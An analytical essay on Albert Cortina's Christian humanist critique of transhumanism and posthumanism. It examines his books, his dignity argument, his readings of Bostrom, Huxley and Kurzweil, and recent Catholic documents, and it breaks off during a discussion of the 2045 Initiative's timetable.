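# Albert Cortina's humanist critique of transhumanism and the posthuman project

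## Who is Albert Cortina, and which transhumanist ideas does he answer?

Albert Cortina (Barcelona, 1961) is a Spanish lawyer and urban planner who has criticised transhumanism since 2013. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the human condition. Cortina objects mainly because he thinks the movement leads to posthumans, beings whose capacities would so far exceed those of present humans that they would no longer count as human. He thinks technology should serve human beings and help them become more fully human. His alternative, which he calls advanced humanism, is based on a Christian idea of the person. Adela Cortina, the Valencia philosopher who also writes on transhumanism, is a different person.

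### From planning law to human enhancement

Cortina came to transhumanism from urban planning. His office, Estudio DTUM, has worked on town plans, landscape and environmental law since 1992, and he has taught ethics to planners at the Autonomous and Polytechnic universities in Barcelona. By June 2024, when he addressed a meeting of Spanish bishops and theologians on the politics of transhumanism, he was a professor at the International University of Catalonia, according to Exaudi's *A look at Transhumanism from Theology* (2024).

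Cortina's background as a planning lawyer shows in his arguments. Planning lawyers take for granted that a community may limit what owners do with their land for the common good, and Cortina wants similar limits on what people do to bodies and minds. His first article on transhumanism includes a paragraph on smart cities.

That article grew out of a workshop on human enhancement (the use of science or technology on the body or mind to raise performance) at the Cistercian monastery of Poblet, in Catalonia, in the summer of 2013. Cortina and Serra (2015), in the book *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, date the workshop to June, as does Cortina in an interview, La Vanguardia's *Albert Cortina* (2015). Cortina (2020), in an article also titled *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, dates it to July. June is more likely because both earlier accounts agree on it, and the book's acknowledgements mention a seminar on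 environmental ethics in Cáceres that July, which he may have confused with the Poblet workshop.

Miquel-Àngel Serra, a biologist who manages research in a neuropharmacology laboratory at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, was also at Poblet. In September 2013 he and Cortina decided to open a public debate, and on the 29th the Barcelona daily La Vanguardia ran two opinion pieces by them under the heading "Humans or posthumans?".

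Cortina's piece is mostly exposition about the technological singularity, the predicted point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. He reports the forecasts of the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil, gives a definition of transhumanism, and asks whether the networked world will end in a democracy of collective intelligence or in "cybernetic totalitarianism". He argues in his own voice only in the last two paragraphs, where he asks for limits on new technologies that nobody may cross, so that a few posthumans never dominate everyone else.

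Serra's article, on enhancement, is the more combative of the two. He argues that the enhancement transhumanists promote would eventually make present humans disappear, perhaps after a period of submission to posthumans. He points out that codes of bioethics forbid changes to germ-line cells, which pass to descendants, and asks whether it would be fair for a few people, "surely the richest", to have the improvements while most went without. Ruiz's October 2015 review, *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*, mistakenly lists both titles as Cortina's text. The book prints Serra's name over the second article, and Ruiz later discusses his questions separately.

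### How a newspaper debate became a book

Readers began to comment on La Vanguardia's website within days. Cortina and Serra kept the debate open for twelve months and ended with 223 texts by 213 people, which the Barcelona publisher Fragmenta published as *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* in March 2015. The two original articles take up six of the book's 525 pages, and the comments fill about 450. A closing part lists 51 keywords with some 250 questions for further discussion. The coordinators gave their royalties to a foundation that supports people with intellectual disabilities. A third edition appeared in 2021. Salmerón (2021), in *La editorial Fragmenta reedita "¿Humanos o posthumanos?" y "El cerebro espiritual"*, counts more than a hundred talks and other events around the book, some in Latin America.

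Some of the comments argue with Cortina. He had written that love and altruism are the key mechanisms of human evolution. Three days later Jaume Busquets, a geographer, answered that hatred and selfishness are just as much part of our natural design, and that we need protection from ourselves. Most contributors, though, were on Cortina's side from the start. In the preface, Màrius Carol, the newspaper's director, describes the participants as having a collective interest and a shared vision.

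The figure of 213 is therefore weak evidence of what people in general think. In *Albert Cortina y Miquel-Àngel Serra, ¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, published in the theological journal Scripta Theologica, García Cuadrado (2016) notes that the participants are educated professionals, mainly from Barcelona, and that the result is no referendum. He finds positions that range from nihilism to evolutionary determinism, with a general lean against posthumanism. Nearly everyone welcomes technology that cures disease. The most common objection is inequality, the fear that enhanced people would become a ruling class, and it rests on an appeal to "nature" that García Cuadrado finds rather vague. He likes the book's unusual structure, calls it experimental, and considers it a good guide to public opinion more than to scholarship. Ruiz praises the range of contributors, who include Buddhists, Muslims, Jews,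 Catholics and unbelievers, but complains that the reading becomes repetitive. Both reviewers wrote from within Catholic academic life, and neither considers how a transhumanist might reply to the book.

Cortina's habit of quoting from the book makes him easy to misquote. His 2020 article consists largely of twenty quotations from it, one of them his own, joined by phrases like "in reality" and "on the other hand" so that they read as one continuous argument. After the word "Personally," for example, he quotes a hope that human beings will keep their dignity, freedom and spirituality, but the "I" of that sentence is José M. Feliu, a personnel and quality director. The philosopher Victoria Camps wrote a line about ageing and death, which says that knowing we must die makes our way of living human. Cortina plainly approves of these sentences, but his reasons may differ from the contributors'.

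Three more books followed within two years:

- *Humanidad infinita* (2016), again with Serra, collects the papers of a summer course that the two directed in Santander on 2–4 September 2015. Cortina and Serra (2016), in *Humanidad Infinita*, bring in specialists whom the newspaper debate had mostly lacked, among them the artificial intelligence researcher Ramón López de Mántaras and the bioethicist Elena Postigo.
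- *Singulares* (2016), also with Serra, deals with the ethics of emerging technologies for people with disabilities.
- *Humanismo avanzado* (2017) is Cortina's alone and sets out his alternative to transhumanism.

Cortina has continued to criticize transhumanism since then, and his tone had hardened by the time Gómez (2021) interviewed him for the magazine Ciudad Nueva. In that interview, *¿A dónde lleva el Transhumanismo?*, he now described transhumanism as a "techno-religion" as well as an ideology.

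### Transhumanism as Cortina presents it

Cortina begins *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, his paper for the Santander course, with the history of the word "transhumanism". He traces it to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, who proposed it in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. (Cortina's Spanish text misprints *nombre*, "name", as *hombre*, "man", in Huxley's proposal.) Cortina adds that Huxley had favoured eugenics for a time and coined the term in horror at how others had used eugenics. This account is too kind to Huxley, who condemned Nazi race policy but did not give up eugenics, and who presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

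Cortina quotes Huxley correctly on the main point, but the quotation is awkward for his critique. Huxley, the first transhumanist in Cortina's genealogy, wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. He was not asking for a posthuman successor species. His idea comes close to what Cortina himself wants, the development of all humanity in all its dimensions, except that Huxley expected no God at the end of the process.

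Cortina credits the word "transhuman" to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, and dates it to 1966. FM-2030 meant a transitional human, and his signs of the transition included prostheses, in vitro fertilisation and a globetrotting way of life. Many people alive in 1966 already met that definition. Cortina mentions this sense, of technology as a lifestyle, but works with a narrower one, in which a transhuman is a human being in transformation, with some physical and mental capacities above the normal human range.

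He then describes a sequence in which people first take nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science into their bodies and brains, and so become transhumans. Over time, human and artificial intelligence fuse irreversibly to produce the posthuman, a new species or "technological organism". A posthuman might be someone's great-grandchild with an altered genome, or a machine with no human ancestor. Cortina quotes the futures researcher Jordi Serra del Pino on silicon beings that would have no need to be human. An objection to one kind of posthuman need not apply to the other. For example, someone might object to editing an embryo because the resulting person has to live with the changes, but that objection doesn't apply to building a machine, which may be dangerous but alters nobody's body.

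He also draws the line between human and posthuman more sharply than transhumanists do. In the 2013 article he says that the posthuman's superiority would remove any ambiguity between the two, since the posthuman would be "completely different and more perfect". In a footnote he links to the Transhumanist FAQ, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled for the World Transhumanist Association. The FAQ describes posthumans as beings who are no longer *unambiguously* human by present standards. That description allows for doubtful cases, and for a person who changes by degrees while remaining the same person, but Cortina's wording rules out both by making the posthuman completely different by definition.

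Cortina starts from a definition of enhancement that he attributes to a 2012 workshop of the European Parliament's technology assessment unit. It covers any modification that aims to improve individual human performance through science-based or technological intervention in the body. He finds this too narrow because it addresses performance but not whether the person as a whole develops. He prefers "perfecting the human project", a phrase from the conclusions of the Poblet workshop.

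### Does Bostrom say that we must enhance ourselves?

The definition of transhumanism that matters most to Cortina is one he quotes and attributes to Bostrom, both in 2013 and in the Santander paper. It describes a movement that affirms "the moral duty" to improve the physical and cognitive capacities of the human species, and to apply new technologies to eliminate unwanted and unnecessary aspects of the human condition: suffering, disease, ageing and even mortality. In the 2015 interview he reuses the phrase, saying that transhumanists typically answer that we have a moral duty to improve ourselves and our children artificially.

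Bostrom's standard definition is weaker and doesn't mention a duty. In the FAQ he writes that transhumanists affirm the "possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason, especially by developing technologies against ageing and for greater human capacities, and by making them widely available. For the stronger wording Cortina cites only "Bostrom, 2005, p. 1-25", the page range of the whole article *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, so the citation doesn't show where the wording appears. The Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's joint statement of principles, is also weaker. The 1998 version claims a moral *right* to extend one's capacities for those who wish to, and the 2009 version favours wide personal choice.

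Some philosophers do argue that enhancement is a duty. John Harris does so in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), and Julian Savulescu holds that parents have a moral obligation to select the possible child with the best prospects. Bostrom thinks societies ought to speed up research against ageing, but that is a demand on research budgets and obliges nobody to take the treatment. Cortina attributes the view of a few authors to the whole movement, and some of those authors would not call themselves transhumanists. CEU Ediciones' *Qué es el transhumanismo* (2025) cautions that not everyone who accepts the label accepts every transhumanist proposal, and that some who make such proposals reject the label.

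If enhancement is a duty, then anyone who declines it does wrong, parents who leave a child as she is have failed her, and a government has at least some reason to apply pressure. An appeal to freedom is a very strong reply to that claim. But it has almost no force if the transhumanist claims only a right to enhancement, because the transhumanist is appealing to freedom too. Cortina then has to show either that some people's free choices harm everyone else, or that the change is wrong even for a person who chooses it fully informed.

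Cortina's fear that a few posthumans will rule over everyone else is an argument of the first kind, and it still stands after the correction. People who don't want enhancement may be unable to get work without it, which would turn a right for some into something close to an obligation for all. But his wording leaves out the part of Bostrom's definition that answers this fear, the demand that the technologies be widely available. Exaudi's account of the 2024 meeting suggests that this omission has since been made good, because one of the texts the bishops were given to discuss was by Bostrom, on the need to turn technological progress into safe and accessible benefits for all humanity. Cortina can fairly reply that it is easier to write such a demand than to get anyone to honour it. The second kind of argument, that some changes are wrong even when a person freely chooses them, needs an account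 of what in a human being is not ours to alter.

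## Why does he think the posthuman project threatens human dignity?

Cortina thinks that transhumanism develops one part of the human being, mainly the intelligence, and ends by putting a different kind of being in the person's place. He doesn't set out the whole argument in any single passage, but the pieces are in Cortina's Santander paper and the texts around it. They fit together as follows:

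1. A person is a unity of four dimensions: bodily, psychological, spiritual and social.
2. Human dignity, the worth that each person has simply as a person, belongs to that whole and does not depend on performance.
3. A change improves a person only if the person can integrate it into all four dimensions.
4. Transhumanism raises single capacities and aims at a successor to present humans.
5. Transhumanism therefore replaces persons instead of improving them, and so fails to respect their dignity.

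The four dimensions come from Lluc Torcal, a Cistercian monk and quantum physicist who commented twice in the 2015 book. Torcal adds that a being with so many dimensions is open, with "an infinite capacity to grow", and that this capacity lies behind every human wish to improve. Cortina quotes him at length, then says himself that there are enough arguments for seeing man as multidimensional and open to the infinite. Step 3 also comes from Torcal. In a longer extract that Cortina printed in 2020, Torcal says that integrating something means making all the dimensions sound together in harmony, and concludes that a technology that tries to boost only one aspect of a person cannot do this.

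Cortina dislikes definitions of enhancement that mention only performance because of step 2. Gómez's magazine presents his book *Singulares* as a reflection on dignity, identity and freedom apart from our abilities or disabilities. But the Tibetan Buddhist monk Thubten Wangchen, whom Cortina quotes at the end of the Santander paper, locates a person's value in the capacity for compassion instead of in physical or mental excellence. Compassion is also a capacity, and a newborn baby doesn't have it yet. If it were the measure of a person's value, a posthuman with more compassion than we have would be worth more than we are. To avoid this, Cortina has to hold that a person's value doesn't depend on any capacity.

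The fourth step in the argument is Cortina's own. In the Santander paper, he writes that transhumanists expect the transhuman and the posthuman to improve and "even replace" present human beings. In *Transhumanismo ¿Inmortalidad cibernética?*, an interview with the Catholic magazine Hogar de la Madre, he says that the movement reduces the human being to a brain, and he notes that researchers who once cared most about the genome now study the connectome, the map of the brain's connections. He adds that conscience, freedom and dignity show that we are not replaceable machines.

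### Integration as a test

Most of the argument depends on step 3, and Torcal's version of that step is too strict. Reading glasses improve one bodily function, and writing began largely as a way of keeping records, yet people have made both part of their whole lives. Cortina's 2020 article quotes a pharmacist, Conxita Salavert, who approves of implants that let someone stand up, and such implants also act on one function.

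The test must therefore be whether the user can fit an enhancement into a life that also contains a body, feelings and other people, not how many aspects of the person its inventor had in mind. This sensible test would rule out a drug that sharpened memory but dulled affection, and allow one that sharpened memory without that effect. Anyone who applied it would have to judge enhancements one at a time instead of rejecting the programme as a whole.

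Step 4 also fits Ray Kurzweil, who expects intelligence to leave biology behind, better than it fits Nick Bostrom. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom counts the capacity to enjoy life and respond with the right emotions as worth extending, along with health and cognition.

If someone grew far beyond the present human range in all four dimensions, becoming healthier, wiser, more prayerful and a better friend, Torcal, who thinks our capacity to grow is infinite, would have to call this an improvement. Yet that person would be posthuman by the usual definition. The five steps are an argument against posthumans who develop unevenly across the four dimensions. To rule out all posthumans, Cortina needs a further premise about what human beings are for.

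### What natural law adds

Cortina looks for that premise in natural law, the view that reason can find moral norms in the nature of human beings and the world. Torcal similarly says that the debate is about what man is and what law follows from his way of being. Cortina called natural law the foundation of both legislation and universal ethics in his first newspaper article, and he reused the sentence in 2020. Natural law would turn a description of the person into a rule that binds even someone who freely and knowingly chooses to break it. Because reason is supposed to discover this rule, it should hold for people of any faith or none.

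The usual objection is that human nature includes much that nobody wants to keep, such as dementia and a readiness for cruelty. Natural law theorists can reasonably reply that by "nature" they mean the goods that complete a human being, such as health, knowledge and friendship, and not everything that occurs in humans. Curing dementia therefore serves our nature. But this reply also helps the transhumanist. If health and knowledge are natural goods, having more of them seems to serve our nature too, and Cortina would have to explain when and why a further increase stops being good.

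Much of Cortina's language resembles personalism, a family of philosophies that take the person, bodily, spiritual and related to others, as the basic moral value. Its best-known authors include Emmanuel Mounier, Jacques Maritain and Karol Wojtyła, who became Pope John Paul II. Cortina's Santander bibliography lists Hans Jonas, Francis Fukuyama and several works by Bostrom, but none of these three personalists. He does quote John Paul II in later articles, but as a pope rather than a philosopher. Two of his phrases may come from their work. "Adequate anthropology" appears in John Paul II's talks on the body, and "integral humanism" is the title of a 1936 book by Maritain. Cortina credits no one for either phrase, and both had long been common in Catholic writing. He shares the personalists' vocabulary, but the texts don't show him working from their arguments, and he mostly asserts things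 that they argue for. Wojtyła, for example, reworked Kant's rule that nobody may use a person merely as a means, which would have helped Cortina explain why replacing people wrongs them.

### An open project with a fixed end

Cortina calls his idea of natural law "dynamic". In the Santander paper, he says that the human project is open in its biological, cultural, technological and spiritual evolution. He also wonders whether future technology might connect life on Earth with conscious life elsewhere in the universe. In Constenla's 2018 interview for El Correo Gallego, *Queda lejos el mundo feliz de la inmortalidad cibernética*, he points out that our species has changed biologically and neurologically over the last ten thousand years. In 2021 he told Gómez that we are not predetermined towards one particular humanity, and that he rather liked the word "irreversible" because it spurs us to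 act.

A transhumanist could agree with all of this and ask why the process should stop short of the posthuman. Cortina answers Gómez a few sentences later, saying that the authentic destiny of the human being is the reunion of the immortal soul with its risen body, to live for ever. The priest Jaime de Cendra, whom Cortina quotes with approval in the Santander paper, concludes that only love, not technology, can bring us to transcendence (for Cortina the reality beyond the material world, ultimately God). Understood this way, Cortina's position is consistent. He regards our destiny as fixed but accepts that technology may change people along the way, and he thinks the mistake is to expect technology to provide what only God can give.

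But the position no longer gives Cortina a boundary. A woman with an edited genome and a lifespan of three hundred years would still die and could still hope for the resurrection, so a doctor couldn't use that belief to decide which alterations to refuse. Torcal advises people to grow in humanity while remaining within the human species. This doesn't provide a boundary either, because when a species changes slowly, no one can identify the first generation that has left it.

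### Could posthumans have dignity too?

Bostrom responded to arguments of this kind in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes the fear that becoming posthuman would itself degrade us from the fear that posthumans would endanger ordinary humans. He also distinguishes dignity as moral status, an inalienable claim to be treated with basic respect, from dignity as a kind of nobility or excellence, which people have in different degrees.

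He thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses, as moral status and as excellence. Societies once denied full moral status to slaves, women and people of other races but later extended it to them, and he sees no reason to exclude people whom technology has changed. He adds that technology has already changed us a great deal. Our long lives, learning and machines might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet nobody thinks we lost our dignity by acquiring them. Human nature in this broad sense is, he writes, "dynamic, partially human-made, and improvable". He also argues that a person who used technology to become calmer, wiser or more compassionate might gain in dignity as excellence. He therefore considers human and posthuman dignity compatible.

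Cortina can't easily reject the first part of this, because his step 2 supports it. If dignity doesn't depend on abilities, then a person cannot lose it by gaining abilities. Dignity also doesn't seem to depend on species. If Neanderthals had survived, few people would think it permissible to own them.

Cortina lists Bostrom's paper in his Santander bibliography, misquoting its title as "In defence of posthumanism dignity", but never discusses it there. He doesn't answer it in his later texts either. When Hogar de la Madre's interviewer asks him about Bostrom, he talks only about the dangers of superintelligent machines. He comes nearest to a reply in *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge* (2025), an essay that dates from 2019. There he says that an artificial intelligence or a future posthuman would find it difficult to acquire spiritual intelligence, by which he means the ability to place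 oneself in relation to the cosmos, death and the meaning of life. He doesn't say that beings without it lack dignity, a claim that would weaken his case by making dignity depend on an ability.

Catholic teaching offers him a better reply. The Church rejects in vitro fertilisation, yet it holds that a child conceived this way has the same dignity as any other. Cortina could say the same of posthumans. Someone's genetically altered great-grandchild would have full dignity, and the wrong would lie in how people produced her. This reply would concede Bostrom's main point. Cortina could then no longer object to what posthumans would be, and would have to show that making them wrongs somebody, even though parents who vaccinate and educate a child also try to raise her capacities and wrong nobody by it. He could still deny that a silicon being with no human ancestor would have a soul.

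### From many faiths to one

If the dignity argument depends on the soul and the resurrection at its critical points, it may give unbelievers no reason to accept it. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez has made this objection to a group of critics, and Cortina reports it fairly in the 2019 essay. Diéguez says that critics such as Michael Sandel, Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas appeal to some basic property of human beings, like the giftedness of life or an inviolable nature, that limits what anyone may do to them. People who don't believe in such a property have no reason to accept the limit. Transhumanists in particular don't think that "against human dignity" refers to anything objective.

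Cortina doesn't try to show that Diéguez is wrong. He says "that is why" Christian theology and his own humanism should now discuss how God will transform human nature when Christ returns. In effect, he gives up on persuading the transhumanist and speaks to believers.

In 2015 Cortina had drawn on a much wider range of sources. The Santander paper closes with three spiritual authors, of whom Wangchen is only one. Abdhafiz Garcia Mora, a follower of a Sufi order, says we must choose between trusting our inventions and awakening to our "divine reality". Josep Maria Soler, the Benedictine abbot of Montserrat, says that human beings naturally strive to overcome their limits but must not try to take God's place. Cortina presents the three as particular visions that each contribute something. They do, but they also disagree. The Sufi finds the divine within us, the abbot insists on the distance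 between creature and Creator, and Buddhists traditionally deny both a creator God and a permanent soul. People can defend the same value for different reasons. Maritain recalled that the thinkers whom UNESCO consulted on human rights in 1947 agreed on a list as long as nobody asked them why. People who agree only in this way can defend dignity together, but they cannot say together whether a posthuman would violate it, because the answer depends on their reasons.

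By 2018 Cortina's grounds were narrower. He told Constenla that advanced humanism understands the human being as "an immortal soul incarnate in a body". To Hogar de la Madre he spoke of a being that we have received from God in his image and likeness, with Jesus Christ as the model. The description of the soul fits poorly with step 1. If a person is a soul that happens to have a body, altering the body threatens the person less than if the two are a unity. This view also has something in common with that of the transhumanist who hopes to move his mind to a computer. The risen body that Cortina mentioned to Gómez in 2021 partly resolves the problem.

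Cortina goes furthest in his 2019 essay, which follows the Mexican theologian Alberto Villasana through the biblical prophecies of the end times. He retells Vladimir Solovyov's story of a brilliant and philanthropic Antichrist, and asks whether the Antichrist of the Apocalypse will be "the most perfect being of the new posthuman race". He also repeats Villasana's account of an 1871 letter in which the Freemason Albert Pike supposedly planned three world wars, the second by setting political Zionism against German nationalism. Nobody has produced this letter, the word "Zionism" came into use only around 1890, and historians regard the story as a fabrication. Only one question here adds to the argument from dignity. Cortina asks in whose image transhumanists want to make their new beings, meaning that humans bear God's image and posthumans would bear only ours. But Christians believe that children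 bear God's image too, even though their parents make them.

Cortina first published the essay in the Italian journal Frontiere on 24 November 2019, so its appearance in Exaudi in September 2025 does not mark the last stage of a steady turn towards prophecy. Three months after the essay first appeared, he published the article in Frontiere that places physicists, physicians and philosophers alongside a Buddhist monk and a cardinal. His religious grounds did become more explicit after 2015, but he continued to include a range of perspectives, and some of the difference comes from the audience he was addressing.

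### A secular route to dignity

The philosopher Adela Cortina defends human dignity against transhumanism without any of this. In *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo* (2022), she argues that we become persons by recognising one another as beings who have dignity and not a price. This is Kant's distinction between things that can be replaced by an equivalent and beings that cannot be replaced. She also treats forecasts with specific dates, such as Kurzweil's singularity in 2045, as utopian rather than scientific.

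Her account doesn't rely on an order that existed before us, so Diéguez's complaint has much less force against it. People treat each other as able to answer and make claims on one another, and they don't have to settle where the soul comes from to do so. Her account also gives a reason to worry about posthumans that Albert Cortina's lacks, namely that beings far above us might stop recognising us as equals.

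Her account bases dignity on recognition, which can in principle extend to any being able to take part in it. It would therefore include a sociable posthuman, and on that point she is closer to Bostrom than to Albert Cortina. Anyone who accepts her account must also explain why infants and people with advanced dementia count fully, since they cannot return recognition. Albert Cortina avoids this difficulty because he holds that God gives each person dignity before anyone else recognizes it.

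### The Catholic documents of 2026

That last idea is central to two Church documents that he has welcomed. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) is about the challenges of transhumanism and posthumanism, and its first chapter deals with development. The Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, spent five years on the text, according to SIR's report of the same title, which also describes the document's warnings about dignity, identity and social justice.

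Cortina's commentary *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Exaudi, 2026) is mostly approving summary. He reports that the Commission treats dignity as a gift that precedes anything a person achieves, so nobody can reduce it to cognitive ability or performance. This makes the religious basis of step 2 explicit. He also reports a distinction that his early work blurs. Transhumanists want to push back human biological limits, whereas posthumanists in the strict sense doubt that there is any human form worth protecting.

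Cortina doesn't mention two differences between the Commission's position and his own. He had argued since 2013 for "perfecting the human project". The Commission, in his own summary, says that the human being is not simply a project to optimise and prefers the word "vocation", a life received as a gift and lived in response to a call. In 2015 he had also hoped that a wise use of technology would allow a "qualitative evolutionary leap" in life and collective consciousness. The Commission concludes that humanity needs a relationship that saves it, not an evolutionary leap beyond its condition. The Commission's language of vocation and gift suits his conclusion better than his own word "project", which suggests something to be improved.

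Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 15 May 2026. In Exaudi's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Cortina summarizes the encyclical's teaching on dignity as "Dignity is not acquired; it is given by God". The Pope also writes that there is an authentic "more than human", which comes through God's grace and not through technology. Cortina's five steps lacked this premise, which only a believer can accept.

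Another of the Pope's arguments relies less on faith. Cortina says the Pope "rightly" finds the critical issue more in the vision behind a technology than in its use. The Pope warns that if people come to see human beings as material to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some are less useful and less worthy, and will make the most vulnerable bear the burden of the species' progress. This is a prediction about how people will treat one another, and it doesn't depend on posthumans lacking dignity. It has some historical support, since governments in the United States, Sweden and Germany sterilised people against their will in the twentieth century in order to improve the population. Those programmes were compulsory, however, whereas Bostrom wants individuals to decide for themselves. The Pope's warning applies to him only if a culture of voluntary enhancement would lead to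 the same contempt, and Cortina offers no evidence that it would.

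## What does he reply to the promises of superintelligence, endless life and an end to suffering?

Bostrom wants individuals to decide for themselves whether to be enhanced, so a lot depends on what transhumanists can offer them. In his Santander paper, Cortina sorts these offers into superintelligence, superlongevity and superwellbeing. He reports the transhumanist case for each at length and mostly without sarcasm. He replies more briefly, and often leaves the reply to contributors to the 2015 book.

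### Can machines think?

Kurzweil expects computing power to keep growing exponentially until artificial intelligence overtakes ours and begins to improve its own designs. Humans would keep up by merging with it. In a passage that Daniel S. Smith quotes on a Times of Israel blog, he predicts that the merger will multiply our intelligence "by a factor of trillions" and dates this singularity to 2045. El Mundo's *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015), an interview with Cortina and Serra, mistakenly gives his date as 2024. In Cortina's summary, the process ends with a non-biological intelligence spreading through the universe.

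Cortina answers the promise of superintelligence by quoting the philosopher Jordi Pigem, who calls artificial intelligence an oxymoron. Pigem writes that machines do not think but only calculate, and that true intelligence is "natural (and cordial)". In 2020 Cortina also cited the priest Lucio Adrián Ruiz, who said that machines by themselves cannot think, love or decide.

Pigem's sentence could mean that some tasks need thought and no machine will manage them. It could also mean that a machine experiences and understands nothing, however well it performs.

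Recent evidence counts against the claim about ability. Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 that a version of its Gemini model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and the contest's coordinators graded them. If a student had written those proofs, we would say that she had been thinking. Pigem could answer that the machine was still only calculating, but then "calculating" includes finding proofs for unfamiliar problems, and the word no longer separates what machines can do from what they cannot.

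The Olympiad result doesn't affect the claim about consciousness, because graders can check every line of a proof without learning whether the system that produced it experienced anything. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he understands no Chinese. Since Searle's argument already assumes perfect answers, better performance by machines doesn't weaken it. Duarte Arias (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial, superinteligencia y mejora cognitiva*, discusses Searle's objection among others and then asks at which levels artificial intelligence amounts to cognitive enhancement. Treating these questions separately is sensible, since a tool can extend what its user can do whether or not the tool is conscious.

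In the passage that Cortina quotes, Pigem suggests that the universe is basically alive, that nothing in it is inert, and that consciousness is the basis of reality. But if nothing is inert, silicon isn't either, so he also needs to explain why consciousness would be everywhere except in computers. The Jesuit anthropologist Xavier Melloni, whom Cortina quotes in 2020, is more careful. He asks whether neurons, natural or artificial, create consciousness or only receive it, and whether artificial brains might then receive it too.

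Cortina doesn't fully agree with Pigem. He himself writes that perhaps no non-biological computer will ever become conscious, "who knows?", and then asks what happens if an artificial intelligence comes to have aims that differ from ours. To La Vanguardia he recommended the open letter on the risks of artificial intelligence that the Future of Life Institute had published in January 2015. His concern about aims has held up much better than the line about calculation, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. *Towards a Non-Reactionary Humanistic Approach to AI* (2023) criticises humanists who rely on weak arguments and outdated concepts when they write about AI. That criticism doesn't apply to Cortina's "who knows?", though he prints Pigem's claim without comment.

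The question about aims has also become more pressing for anyone who worries about posthumans. The philosopher Antonio Diéguez writes in Letras Libres (2026) that transhumanists and Silicon Valley executives now expect a benevolent superintelligence to bring us into the posthuman phase, and that technology magnates use this story to reject regulation. Insisting that machines cannot really think does little to answer them.

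Cortina's better reply concerns value. Kurzweil treats intelligence as the most important phenomenon in the universe, but Cortina asks whether intelligence or love makes us more human. He told El Mundo that the authentic singularity is "the universal force of Love". No mathematical result could refute that view. However, it only challenges Kurzweil's decision to rank intelligence first, and doesn't answer a transhumanist who wants to be both more intelligent and more loving.

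### Repairing the ageing body

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey treats ageing as accumulated damage. Metabolism harms cells and tissues as it keeps us alive, and illness follows once enough damage has built up. De Grey proposes that doctors leave metabolism as it is and periodically repair, replace or neutralise the damaged structures, early enough that the total never rises much above that of a young adult. He calls the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). It remains unproven in people, and nobody has yet outlived Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

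Bostrom made the moral case in a fable, which González López (2026) retells in *¿Obstáculo técnico o lugar de promesa?*. A dragon eats thousands of people every day. Philosophers and religious leaders console the victims and explain why the dragon has its place in the order of the world, until people finally use science to kill it. The dragon stands for death, especially death from ageing, and the fable makes those who defend death look foolish.

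Cortina answers de Grey by asking how we would share natural resources among so many people, who would own the treatments, how long we would work, and whether we would get bored. On boredom, he reports the transhumanists' reply that growing intelligence would keep supplying new experiences. The other questions are good reasons to plan ahead but weak reasons to let people die, just as protecting the pension system would be a weak reason to hold back a cure for cancer.

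Victoria Camps makes a deeper objection. She argues that knowing we must die shapes how we live, so trying to change that would end the human condition. But de Grey's treatment wouldn't remove that knowledge, because people who never aged could still drown or be hit by a car. If their risk of death stayed at one in two thousand a year, half of them would be dead within about 1,400 years. Like us, they would know that they had to die but not when. Camps's argument is stronger against a mind with backup copies. She also doubts that more years would mean more well-being, which is a fair doubt if those years are spent in long decline but a weaker one if they are spent in good health.

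Cortina quotes Camps with approval, but he can't accept her argument as it stands. In a 2019 article on immortality, republished as Cortina (2025), in *Immortality*, he says that human beings "were created to be immortal", and he cites Augustine's view that the body escaped corruption as long as the soul was united to God. On that view, mortality is something that went wrong with us, so it cannot be what makes us human. González López points out that Christians, like transhumanists, regard death as an enemy. Cortina's view of death is therefore closer to Bostrom's than to Camps's, but he disagrees with Bostrom about who can defeat it.

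### The 2045 timetable

The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov wants to leave the body behind altogether. He gave dates for his 2045 Initiative, which Cortina sets out in the Santander paper, so its promises can be checked.

| Period | What the Initiative expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | Affordable android "avatars", in general use, that people control through a brain-computer interface | Laboratory demonstrations; no such product in general use |
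| 2020–2025 | Life support for a human brain outside the body, linked to a robot | Not achieved |
| 2030–2035 | A computer model of the brain and of consciousness, then transfer of a person's mind to an artificial carrier | Not yet due |
| 2045 | Minds in new bodies, eventually holographic ones, with far greater powers | Not yet due |

Before the period began, scientists had already shown that the control in the first stage was possible. Hochberg and colleagues reported in Nature in 2012 that a paralysed woman had used a brain implant to steer a robotic arm and drink from a bottle. In 2019 Benabid and colleagues described in The Lancet Neurology a paralysed man who moved an exoskeleton using sensors over his brain, while a ceiling harness kept him from falling. These results were remarkable, but they involved only a few patients and were a long way from an android that ordinary people could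 buy.

The second stage failed more completely. No surgeon has kept a human brain alive outside the body and connected it to a robot. Vrselja and colleagues reported in Nature in 2019 that they had pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs four hours after slaughter and restored some cell functions, but they found none of the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies awareness.

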